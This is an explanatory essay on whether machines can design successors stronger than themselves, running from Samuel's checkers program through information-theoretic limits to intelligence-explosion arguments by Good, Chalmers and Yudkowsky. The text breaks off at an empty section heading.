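# Evidence on systems designing successors more capable than themselves

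## What it means to design something stronger than oneself

A system designs a successor stronger than itself when it produces another system, or a revised version of itself, that performs better than it does. Engineers and philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether machines can do this and what it would prove. The question has become practical now that AI companies use their models to help build the next ones.

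In one of the earliest cases, Arthur Samuel programmed an IBM 704 computer to improve its own game of checkers. He concluded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

### Samuel's checkers program

The program chose its moves by tracing possible moves and replies from the current position, usually at least three moves deep. It scored the positions it reached, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. The score was a weighted sum of piece advantage, which was a fixed part of it, and 16 terms that each measured some other feature of the board. The program drew these terms from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. He did not know how much weight each term deserved, or even whether a high value was good or bad.

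Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score that look-ahead produced one move later. If the later score was higher, the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised the position's earlier score. Beta's weights stayed fixed during each game, and if Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. After a certain number of losses, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to move Alpha away from weights that had stopped improving.

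Samuel saw that his method seemed circular, because the scoring formula could only be improved by measuring it against itself. His solution relied on a rough formula becoming more reliable the further ahead the program applies it. Counting the pieces ten moves ahead, for example, is a much better guide to who is winning than counting them now.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha, the learning player in Samuel's checkers program, improved erratically from extremely poor play to what observers called better than average. At least 20 different terms in its scoring formula had the largest weight at some point. Samuel then changed the learning procedure in several places, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

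The program could outplay Samuel, but it was not a strong player. In 1962 it won a much-publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who found that Nealey's tournament results never supported IBM's description and that Nealey lost a drawn position through one elementary mistake. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

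Still, the program had surpassed its author. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can give out only what someone has put into it, citing the checkers programs as evidence that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Samuel, who had written the program, disagreed. In a reply in the same journal, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

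Both men were partly right. Samuel could not have written down the weights that Alpha learned, but he supplied the rules, the list of terms, the learning procedure and the goal. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the same procedure would have learned to play give-away checkers better and better.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Stronger than its maker" can mean three things. These meanings are easier to separate if we call whatever produces another system the designer, and the system it produces the successor.

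A designer may produce something good at a task that the designer cannot do at all. Biological evolution is the standard case. Mutation and recombination generate variants, differences in survival and reproduction decide which variants persist, and over several billion years this process has produced eyes, wings and brains. Evolution has no aims or plan, and it cannot see, fly or play checkers. It therefore shows that a design need not exist in the designer beforehand. It shows little about whether a designer can exceed itself, because evolution has no skill at checkers for its products to exceed. Evolution also takes a great deal of time and resources, and it relies on an environment that tests every candidate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the comparison by mapping three routes by which AI might improve AI (better code and designs, better data, and division of labour among many agents)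 onto the evolutionary processes thought to have raised human cognitive ability.

A system may instead produce a version of itself that is better at the same task. Alpha played checkers both at the start and after 28 games, so the stronger version is simply the one that wins more games when the two play each other.

A much bigger claim is that the successor is the better designer. The late Alpha played better than the early Alpha, but Samuel's rule for changing weights and his list of terms stayed the same. When the learning proved unstable, Samuel, not Alpha, repaired the procedure. A better scoring formula could still have improved Alpha's learning, because Alpha used the formula to judge its own moves as well as to choose them. The two series of games do not isolate that effect, and Samuel expected further improvement to get harder as learning went on.

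A better version of a system is not necessarily a better designer, though people easily assume it is. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without any recursive improvement. They distinguish better behaviour, a better learning procedure and a better improver (the component that revises the procedure), and ask for a different experiment to establish each.

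### Task gain and recursive gain

A successor shows a *task gain* when it does the target task better than its predecessor, and a *recursive gain* when it is also better at producing the next improvement, given the same work and information. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the second idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who in the 2000s defined recursive self-improvement as the kind that expands a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on a task.

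Peter Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, turned this into a criterion that one can test. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

- The predecessor helped to produce the successor. Changing some part of the predecessor would have changed how the successor came about.
- The successor can make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a larger one with the same work and information.

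Let *w*(*r*) be the least work that a system *r* needs to produce an improvement of a given size over itself, with a fixed amount of outside information. If *r*₀ helps to produce *r*₁, there is a recursive gain when *w*(*r*₁) < *w*(*r*₀). Improvement is measured relative to the system itself because a successor that starts nearer to a fixed target can reach it sooner even if each further step of the same size is no easier.

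The criterion is hard to meet repeatedly. If work comes in whole steps and the first improvement takes 1,000 of them, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times before it reaches one. A longer chain has to come from larger improvements or a different allowance of information. Yet a single recursive gain need not involve anything one would call intelligence. In Sunehag's example, a procedure looks up words in an unsorted catalogue and keeps the partial sorting it does along the way. Each search in a finite series reduces the work needed for the next, and undoing the first division made in one round removes that reduction in the next. Evolution may offer a natural example of feedback into the search, though perhaps not a full recursive gain. Sunehag cites work by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which learning during an organism's lifetime helps to guide evolutionary search.

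A system that rewrites itself can therefore fail the test. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a distinction between structural recursion, in which a revision controls later rounds of improvement, and effective recursion, in which those rounds produce better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. Structural recursion is visible in the code, but showing effective recursion takes an experiment that gives the old and new improvers the same starting point and budget, and few researchers have run one. Of a group of 26 works in the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), only 4 make that comparison.

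### The system boundary

Whether a system has designed something stronger than itself depends partly on the *system boundary*, the stated line between what counts as part of the designer (code, data, computing power, people) and what comes from outside. Moving this line can reverse the conclusion even when the facts stay the same.

Suppose a program searches for ways to speed up a route planner and takes ten hours of computing to find its first 1 percent speed-up. Meanwhile, an engineer spends eight hours writing a library of tested routines, and with that library the program finds another 1 percent in six hours. If the system is the program alone, there is no recursive gain, because the program didn't help write the library and would presumably have needed only six hours the first time too if the library had been there. If the system includes the engineer, there is a recursive gain, because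 the system produced the library in the first round and the library made the second round faster. If an engineer's hour and a machine's hour count alike, the library has saved as much time as it took to write after two rounds of use.

Because that last assumption is a large one, Sunehag counts human and machine work separately. When AI agents take over coding and experiments, human effort per improvement can fall while machine computation per improvement rises. If people were the bottleneck, improvements then arrive sooner, even though the total work has grown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents and automated tests together, so anyone who claims it is happening has to specify how much people contribute and where.

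If we count both the code of Samuel's program and its list of terms as part of the system, the whole rise in playing strength came from within the system. If we exclude the list, each new term that Alpha tried counts as a hint from Samuel.

### Machine-learning terms and the Elo scale

Most recent cases involve *neural networks*. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. The weights are the network's *parameters*. A large modern network has billions of them, while Samuel's formula used 16 adjustable weights at a time. *Training* means adjusting the parameters, usually in many small steps, so that the network's outputs do better on some measure. Samuel considered neural networks but decided against them because the computers of his day could only simulate networks much smaller than animal nervous systems.

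In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For a robot learning to grasp, the reward might be 1 for a stable hold and 0 otherwise. Whatever supplies the reward is an *evaluator*, the general name for anything that scores candidates and so determines which ones to keep. In checkers, the evaluator was the result of the game together with Samuel's look-ahead score.

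A *language model* is a neural network trained on large collections of text, such as books, web pages and source code, to predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers usually train it further, and often run it inside other software that writes its prompts, checks its answers and decides whether to try again. Sunehag points out that people who say a model "knows" something may mean the parameters alone or the whole system, including this software, which is another instance of the boundary problem.

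*Compute* is the amount of computation used to train or run a system. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

The usual measure of strength in games is the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated *d* points above another has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. In a game without draws, the stronger player therefore wins about 76 percent of the time with a 200-point gap and 91 percent with a 400-point gap. Alpha's 18 wins, 6 draws and 4 losses give a score of 75 percent, close to the 76 percent expected from a 200-point gap, although both players kept changing and the result is not a proper rating. A successor rated 200 points above its predecessor shows a task gain, but a recursive gain would require the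 successor to produce the next 200 points with less work.

### Three views and where they part

People who look at such cases tend towards one of three views. The first is that the extra ability comes from outside the system, from the people, data and computing power that went into it, as Samuel argued in 1960. The second is that better designers keep producing better designers, as the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 when he imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could design still better machines. The third is that a system can improve only as far as something can reliably tell a better candidate from a worse one.

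Interpretations of Samuel's checkers program differ first over who designed it. One can treat his 38 terms as the design and the learned weights as mere tuning, or treat the weights as the part of the design he could not supply. He had wanted the program to invent its own terms, but reported that nobody had a satisfactory scheme for doing so.

They also disagree about whether a system needs outside examples. Samuel used recorded games by checkers masters to measure his program's play and to choose the weights for a simpler version that memorised positions. Another version, Alpha, learned from play. DeepMind's program AlphaZero later took self-play much further in chess. It is much less clear whether the same is possible where there are no rules for determining the winner.

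An evaluator can be crude if other checks support it. Samuel's was crude but worked, with look-ahead to make its scores more accurate and the rules of checkers to determine who won. Without such checks, a crude evaluator may reward the wrong thing, as the reversed piece count would have done.

The other two disputes concern what happens over many rounds. One is whether a better player, model or program also becomes better at producing further improvements. The other is whether gains shrink. Samuel judged that his tests had reached diminishing returns, and he thought the most promising next step was to get the program to generate its own terms. His results don't show whether the program was running out of terms or whether this kind of self-improvement slows down whatever the terms are.

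## The view that the extra ability comes from outside

When Samuel insisted in 1960 that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, the idea was more than a century old. In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. But in the fuller passage, which appears in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she also thought the Engine would help people by "making available what we are already acquainted with", and she expected that rearranging formulas to suit it would throw new light on mathematics.

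Modern defenders of this view accept that a successor can beat its predecessor. But they argue that a system cut off from outside people, data and equipment would stop improving, however many successors it designed.

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines in a much-debated 2017 essay, excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence lies in civilisation and that people are currently limited by their environment, not their brains, so giving one machine a better brain would do little.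 Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected intelligence to keep growing as civilisation and AI advance, but only linearly.

He also used the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this "not a promising sign", because the theorem is a trivial statement about random problems. Yudkowsky explained the objection with coin tosses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still give even odds on the next toss after a thousand heads in a row. Someone who assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias will soon bet on heads, and will lose very little if the coin turns out to be fair. The theorem averages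 over possible worlds that mostly have no patterns, whereas a designer only has to succeed in the actual world.

The argument from culture is harder to dismiss. Chollet pointed to feral children, who grow up outside human society and cannot later learn a language. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation had no teacher either: "we didn't learn from aliens". Whether the extra ability comes from outside therefore depends on what counts as the system. A single brain gets nearly all of it from outside, but humanity as a whole produced its own culture. The feral children show how much one person depends on others, but not that a large group of machines, sharing notes and tools as people do, would need somebody else to supply its culture. Humanity did have one outside source, though, because people kept correcting their mistakes through contact with the physical world.

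### The program-length bound

Mathematics offers two exact versions of Lovelace's claim. One uses *algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts, on some fixed reference computer. If a program *p* prints *x*, then

*K*(*x*) ≤ |*p*| + *c*

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits and *c* is a constant that does not depend on *x*. The proof takes one line. Since *p* already prints *x*, the shortest program that does so cannot be longer than *p*, apart from the *c* bits that tell the reference computer how to read the language of *p*.

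The bound looks devastating for self-improvement. Let *x*₀ be the complete code of a system, including the procedure it uses to redesign itself, and let *x*ₙ be its successor after *n* rounds with no outside input and no random choices. Anyone who has *x*₀ and the number *n* can reproduce *x*ₙ by running the process again, so

*K*(*x*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*x*₀) + *K*(*n*) + *c*.

Writing down a number up to a million takes about 20 bits. So if a system with billions of bits of code redesigned itself a million times, the last successor would, by this measure, contain almost no information that the original did not.

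But complexity measures the length of the shortest description, not ability. A billion random bits have nearly the highest complexity possible for a string of that length, yet they are useless. A good sorting program may be no longer than a bad one. The bound would limit ability only if every gain in ability required more complexity, and that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### The data processing inequality

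The other argument comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information, which deals with uncertainty. Let *W* be some unknown fact about the world, *X* the outputs of a teacher, and *Y* a student trained only on those outputs. The *data processing inequality* states that

*I*(*Y*;*W*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*W*).

Here *I*(*Y*;*W*), the *mutual information* between *Y* and *W*, is the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The teacher's outputs in turn carry no more information about *W* than the teacher holds. Suppose a safe has a random ten-digit combination and the teacher has seen four of the digits. The teacher's students cannot learn the other six from it, and neither can their own students, however long they train.

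Hector Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, applied this inequality to language models that train on their own output. The first version of the paper concluded that no growth in intelligence is possible in such a closed loop. A later version rests more weight on a simpler argument about imitation. Let *Q* be the probabilities that the teacher gives to different texts, and *R* those that the student gives. Training a language model on the teacher's texts minimises the student's average error, which equals

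*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*).

*H*(*Q*) is the unpredictability of the teacher's texts, which the student cannot change. *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero when the two match, so a perfect student is an exact copy of the teacher. If successors reliably get better, something besides imitation must be causing the improvement, such as a filter that throws out wrong answers. Zenil counts that filter as part of the learning system.

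This is a strong result about pure imitation. The data processing inequality limits ability less than it appears to, for three reasons.

A student is limited to its teacher's information only if it has no other source. Zenil therefore adds a term for background information, and a student already trained on other text can end up with more information than its teacher.

The inequality also ignores the cost of finding things. In an example of Zenil's, a list has *n* places and a single mark in one of them, with every place equally likely. The full list settles the question, but a learner that can inspect only *b* places gains on average

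log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*)

bits about where the mark is. With 1,024 places, the full list holds 10 bits. A learner that can look at half of it gets 5.5 bits, and one that can look at all of it gets all 10. The extra 4.5 bits come from more looking, with no new data.

Most importantly for games and mathematics, the inequality does not limit how well a system can work out facts that follow from what it already has. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so there is only one possible answer, and in Shannon's theory a quantity with one possible value carries zero bits. A world champion and a beginner who both know the rules therefore both have zero mutual information with that answer, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, even though the champion would beat the beginner.

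### Endgame tables and computational depth

Turing (1950) had already made this point in his reply to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences at once. People who assume this will see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". He also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict the next one.

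Chess endgame tables are a larger example. Such a table lists every position with a small number of pieces, together with its result under perfect play. To build one, a program starts from the positions in which Black is checkmated. If White can move from a position to one of these, the program marks that position as a win for White. If all of Black's moves from a position lead to marked positions, it marks that position too. It repeats these two steps until it finds no more positions to mark. It then does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. When a capture removes a piece, the program looks up the result in a table for fewer pieces.

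In 2018 Bojun Guo used Ronald de Man's generator to complete a set of tables for chess endgames with seven pieces. The set covers about 424 trillion positions, and revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that it takes up 18.4 terabytes, or roughly 0.35 bits per position. In one of those positions the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture, a line of play that nobody put into the program.

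By the program-length bound, all this perfect play has very low complexity. Even if the generator and the rules of chess together took up a megabyte, the tables would contain less than a ten-millionth of the information their size suggests. But producing them took a lot of computation. Guo ran the generator for months on two large machines, the bigger of which could run 384 threads at once.

*Computational depth* is a measure of that work. Sunehag, building on earlier work by Charles Bennett, defines an output's depth as the least work needed to produce it from a description at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The description must be short because a long program that contained the finished tables could print them without working them out. Endgame tables have low complexity and great depth. A random string is the opposite, because its shortest description is roughly the string itself,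 and copying it out takes no search.

Information and computation can substitute for each other. In one of Sunehag's examples, a short program recognises one particular string of *n* bits, and a search tries candidates in order until it finds that string. With a hint that gives the first *λ* bits, the search needs up to 2^(*n* − *λ*) tests. For a 40-bit string, that is about 1.1 trillion tests without a hint and about a million with a 20-bit hint. An endgame table is like a hint that gives the whole string. The rules already imply everything in the table, but a player who has it can look up in a moment what would take months to compute.

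A defender of the outside view can point out that the computers also came from outside, which affects who can afford such a project. But the same computers running a bad program would have produced nothing useful, and if using bought hardware made a gain external, no machine could ever improve by its own efforts. The human contribution supports the view better. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) reports that optimising the code made generating the tables nearly five times faster. People, rather than the generator, made that improvement, so the tables show that ability can come from computation without showing that a designer can improve itself.

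Computation also does not always yield something worth learning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They applied each rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly throughout training on rule 54. The three rules are equally short, and the researchers used the same amount of computation on each, but only rule 54 gave the models a lot to learn.

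To measure the difference, Finzi and colleagues look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data within a time limit, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. They call the length of that program the data's *epiplexity*. It is low for rule 15, where a simple program predicts everything, low for rule 30, where no feasible program helps, and high for rule 54. Unlike Shannon information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. It measures how much structure a learner can pick up, but the researchers note that this structure may not help with a particular task.

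### Ashby's random variation and von Neumann's threshold

In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He argued that it could, if the designer gave it a source of random variation and a way of selecting among the results. Random changes produce ways of playing that the designer never thought of, and selection keeps the ones that win. The designer must be able to recognise a win, which is much easier than knowing how to get one.

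The program-length bound applies only to systems that take nothing from outside, so it does not limit a system that uses random bits, which count as input. Random bits can make a successor arbitrarily complex, but they contain no information about chess. Selection has to supply that information, and it does so slowly. Turing observed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A series of 28 checkers games, each won, lost or drawn, can convey at most about 44 bits through its results. Samuel's program did not have to rely on results alone, because it also adjusted its weights after every move by looking ahead.

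It is less clear that the selection in Ashby's argument comes from outside. A program that contains the rules of chess can play against itself and determine who won. It can also replace true randomness with a pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output looks random. The program-length bound then applies in full again, but the machine can still end up beating its designer. Selecting a better drug is different, because no program contains the rules that determine which molecule cures a patient.

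In the late 1940s, John von Neumann wondered why machines seem to build only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complicated ones. In manuscripts quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he proposed that an automaton with fewer than a critical number of parts can only make something less complicated than itself. Above that size, automata can build others as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive".

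Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine had two components: an automaton that builds whatever a tape describes, and a tape that describes the automaton. The machine reads the tape to build a new body, then copies the tape and gives the copy to its offspring. Because the machine copies the tape instead of building it from a description, the tape does not need to describe itself, which would require an endless series of nested descriptions. A change to the tape alters the offspring and passes to all later generations.

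This is consistent with the program-length bound, although a line of ever more complicated machines might seem to need ever longer descriptions. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", so he was concerned with how involved an object's purposeful operations are, not how involved the object itself is. That is ability, which the bound does not limit. He also imagined his machines in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of parts floating around, so they were not closed systems.

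Turing described a similar threshold for ideas. He compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance, which dies away if the pile is too small and keeps growing if it is large enough. He thought most minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, but a few produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that this was not a convincing argument.

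Neither man said where the threshold lies. Von Neumann's work refutes the general principle that a machine can only make something simpler than itself, but it doesn't establish whether a given system is above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues place current language models below an analogous threshold because there is no evidence that they can fully inspect and simulate their own workings. They present this as a judgement about how the models are built, which does not follow from von Neumann's argument or from the mathematics of self-reference alone.

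### What a closed system cannot find out

Part of the outside view holds up, but it is narrower than Lovelace's remark. Given enough computation, a closed system can work out anything that its rules and data already imply, but nothing else. For example, if neither its data nor the physics it already has determines how a new battery material behaves at low temperature, a person or an instrument has to measure it.

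The first version of Zenil's paper proposed searching for short programs that could have generated the data, and presented this as a way to escape the data processing inequality. The later, more careful version accepts that no method escapes it, and no longer treats everything a system generates for itself as closed off from outside information. A chess program may produce all its own games, but the rules and the definition of a win stay fixed however the program changes. A proof checker provides a similarly fixed standard for mathematics, as does a clock for a program that tries to make code run faster. Outside information need not be human text, which may add little if it repeats what a model has already learned.

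The first version also claimed that a system must degenerate once the share of outside data in its training falls towards zero. This was an argument about model collapse, the loss of variety in models that train on their own output. Zenil has since shown that the total of the shares across all rounds matters more than the share in any one round. In a simplified model without sampling error, suppose outside data makes up a half of the training mix in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. The original error disappears completely, even though the share falls towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains permanently.

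When a successor seems to have outgrown its designer, one has to list what came from outside through rules, data, experiments and people. The human contribution is the easiest to overlook. In automated searches for neural-network designs, for instance, people usually choose which designs the search can produce.

Removing an input and seeing whether the gain survives tells us more about how much of the ability the input explains than counting its bits does. The rules of chess, for example, take few bits to state but have enormous consequences. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started from a large store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none of them and, as Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply for MIRI, reached a level far above any human player after three days of playing against itself. This showed that the human games were dispensable, although the program could not have done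 without the rules of Go.

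## The view that better designers keep designing better ones

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good predicted that people would one day put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

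The first step follows almost from the definition. If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than any of theirs, including itself. The weak point is that large teams build advanced machines, and a machine that designs better than any single person may not design better than the team that built it. Running many copies might make up the difference.

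The definition does not guarantee a second step of the same size, because the successor may be hardly any better at designing than the machine that made it.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention intervenes:

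1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades.

One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve, such as machine learning, where developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron would not qualify, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

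The third premise depends on a chain of designers. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and *δ* the difference in intelligence between them. If each system in the chain creates another that exceeds it by at least *δ*, enough repetitions lead to AI++. The chain continues because of the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

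The thesis only has to hold until systems reach AI++. If a hundredfold increase is enough for that and each generation is 10 percent better than the last, it has to hold for 49 generations. The argument works for any ability that improves the capacity to create systems with more of that ability, so it doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is a plausible candidate, but an explosion in programming ability would matter much less if scientific or political ability did not rise with it.

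The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admitted that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. On the Elo scale, for example, only differences between ratings are meaningful, so it makes no sense to call one chess program 10 percent stronger than another. He limited the argument to scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but those judgements don't help much in comparing two systems that are both far more intelligent than we are.

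### Returns of 110, 100 and 90 percent

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100, on some scale where such numbers make sense, and its first successor gains 10 points. Later progress depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

| Each gain as a share of the last | First three gains | Ability after 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
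| 110% | 10, 11, 12.1 | 133 | 259 | 11,739 | none |
| 100% | 10, 10, 10 | 130 | 200 | 600 | none |
| 90% | 10, 9, 8.1 | 127 | 165 | 199 | 200 |

With returns of 110 percent, every generation is 10 percent better than its predecessor, which is the proportionality thesis with *δ* as a ratio. With returns of 100 percent, ability rises by the same number of points each time, which is the thesis with *δ* as a difference. Both series eventually pass any level, but after 50 steps the first is almost 20 times as high as the second. With returns of 90 percent, the system improves at every step but never reaches 200. Returns diminish faster in Chalmers's own example, where generations improve by 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, and would end up only about 21 percent above where they started.

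If each step uses the same work and outside information, all three rows show task gains at every step, but only the first shows recursive gains. In the second row, each successor is better than its predecessor at the task but no better or worse at producing the next 10-point gain.

The table measures progress in steps rather than years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats generation time, the time from one system to its successor, as central. If that time is fixed, ability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however fast the gains grow. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and even equal gains of 10 points would pass every finite level by then. The 90 percent series would still stay below 200, but it would approach that limit sooner. Physical limits would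 stop generations from getting shorter well before ability became infinite, so the practical question is how capable systems become before that happens.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the whole dispute as a question about return on investment, asking how much additional cognitive work a system can do as a result of the cognitive work it puts into improving its hardware or algorithms.

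Like Turing, Yudkowsky used an atomic pile as an illustration. His was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction keeps growing if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1. The physicist Enrico Fermi let *k* reach 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Had *k* been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates the size of a return from the time it takes to arrive, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI.

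Yudkowsky described three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. A system that invests a million units of work gets back about 14, and adding 14 to the next investment makes almost no difference. In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems gradually take over work in a world economy that already grows exponentially. This would still be dramatic. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the economy would double every one to twelve months. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are large and quick enough for one system to pull far ahead, for instance by rewriting its own software.

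The best argument for the third case is that people have never been able to use their inventions to redesign their own brains. They invented farming, science and computers with brains of essentially the same design. If a fixed designer can produce exponential economic growth, a designer that improves along with its products should do better. Yudkowsky added that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to have become drastically harder.

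Other evidence is less favourable. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating only linearly. Better algorithms helped much more. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power. But people wrote those algorithms, so the comparison shows that better designs were possible, not that a chess program could find them. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covers all these cases, and proposed modelling the causes of each instead of picking a favourite curve.

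### Progress without good research judgement

A more recent version of the argument does not need a machine that surpasses people at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) starts by observing that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic's Claude models are already good at this work and, according to the company, now write more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase. So even if models never learn to choose good research problems, each researcher can direct much more work than before, and Anthropic expects the acceleration to compound.

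*From AGI to ASI* provides independent support for the first part of this. It attributes most of the past decade's gains in AI training efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But people with good judgement chose which changes to try, so this record doesn't show how well the same process would work with poorer choices.

The gains also cannot compound indefinitely. Suppose that choosing directions and judging results makes up 5 percent of the work, and that only people can do it, at a fixed speed. If models do the other 95 percent ten times faster, the whole process runs about 6.9 times faster. Making the models another ten times faster raises that to 16.8. Infinitely fast models would raise it only to 20, which is less than three times the pace reached after the first tenfold improvement.

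This is Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that Anthropic itself applies to organisations. The company reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. A twentyfold acceleration would still be enormous, and progress would continue after the pace reached its ceiling. But for the pace to keep rising, people's share of the work has to keep shrinking, either because models need less direction or because they acquire the judgement that, according to the argument, they wouldn't need. Anthropic thinks they might acquire it, since models have learned other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining jokes.

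### Thorstad's objection

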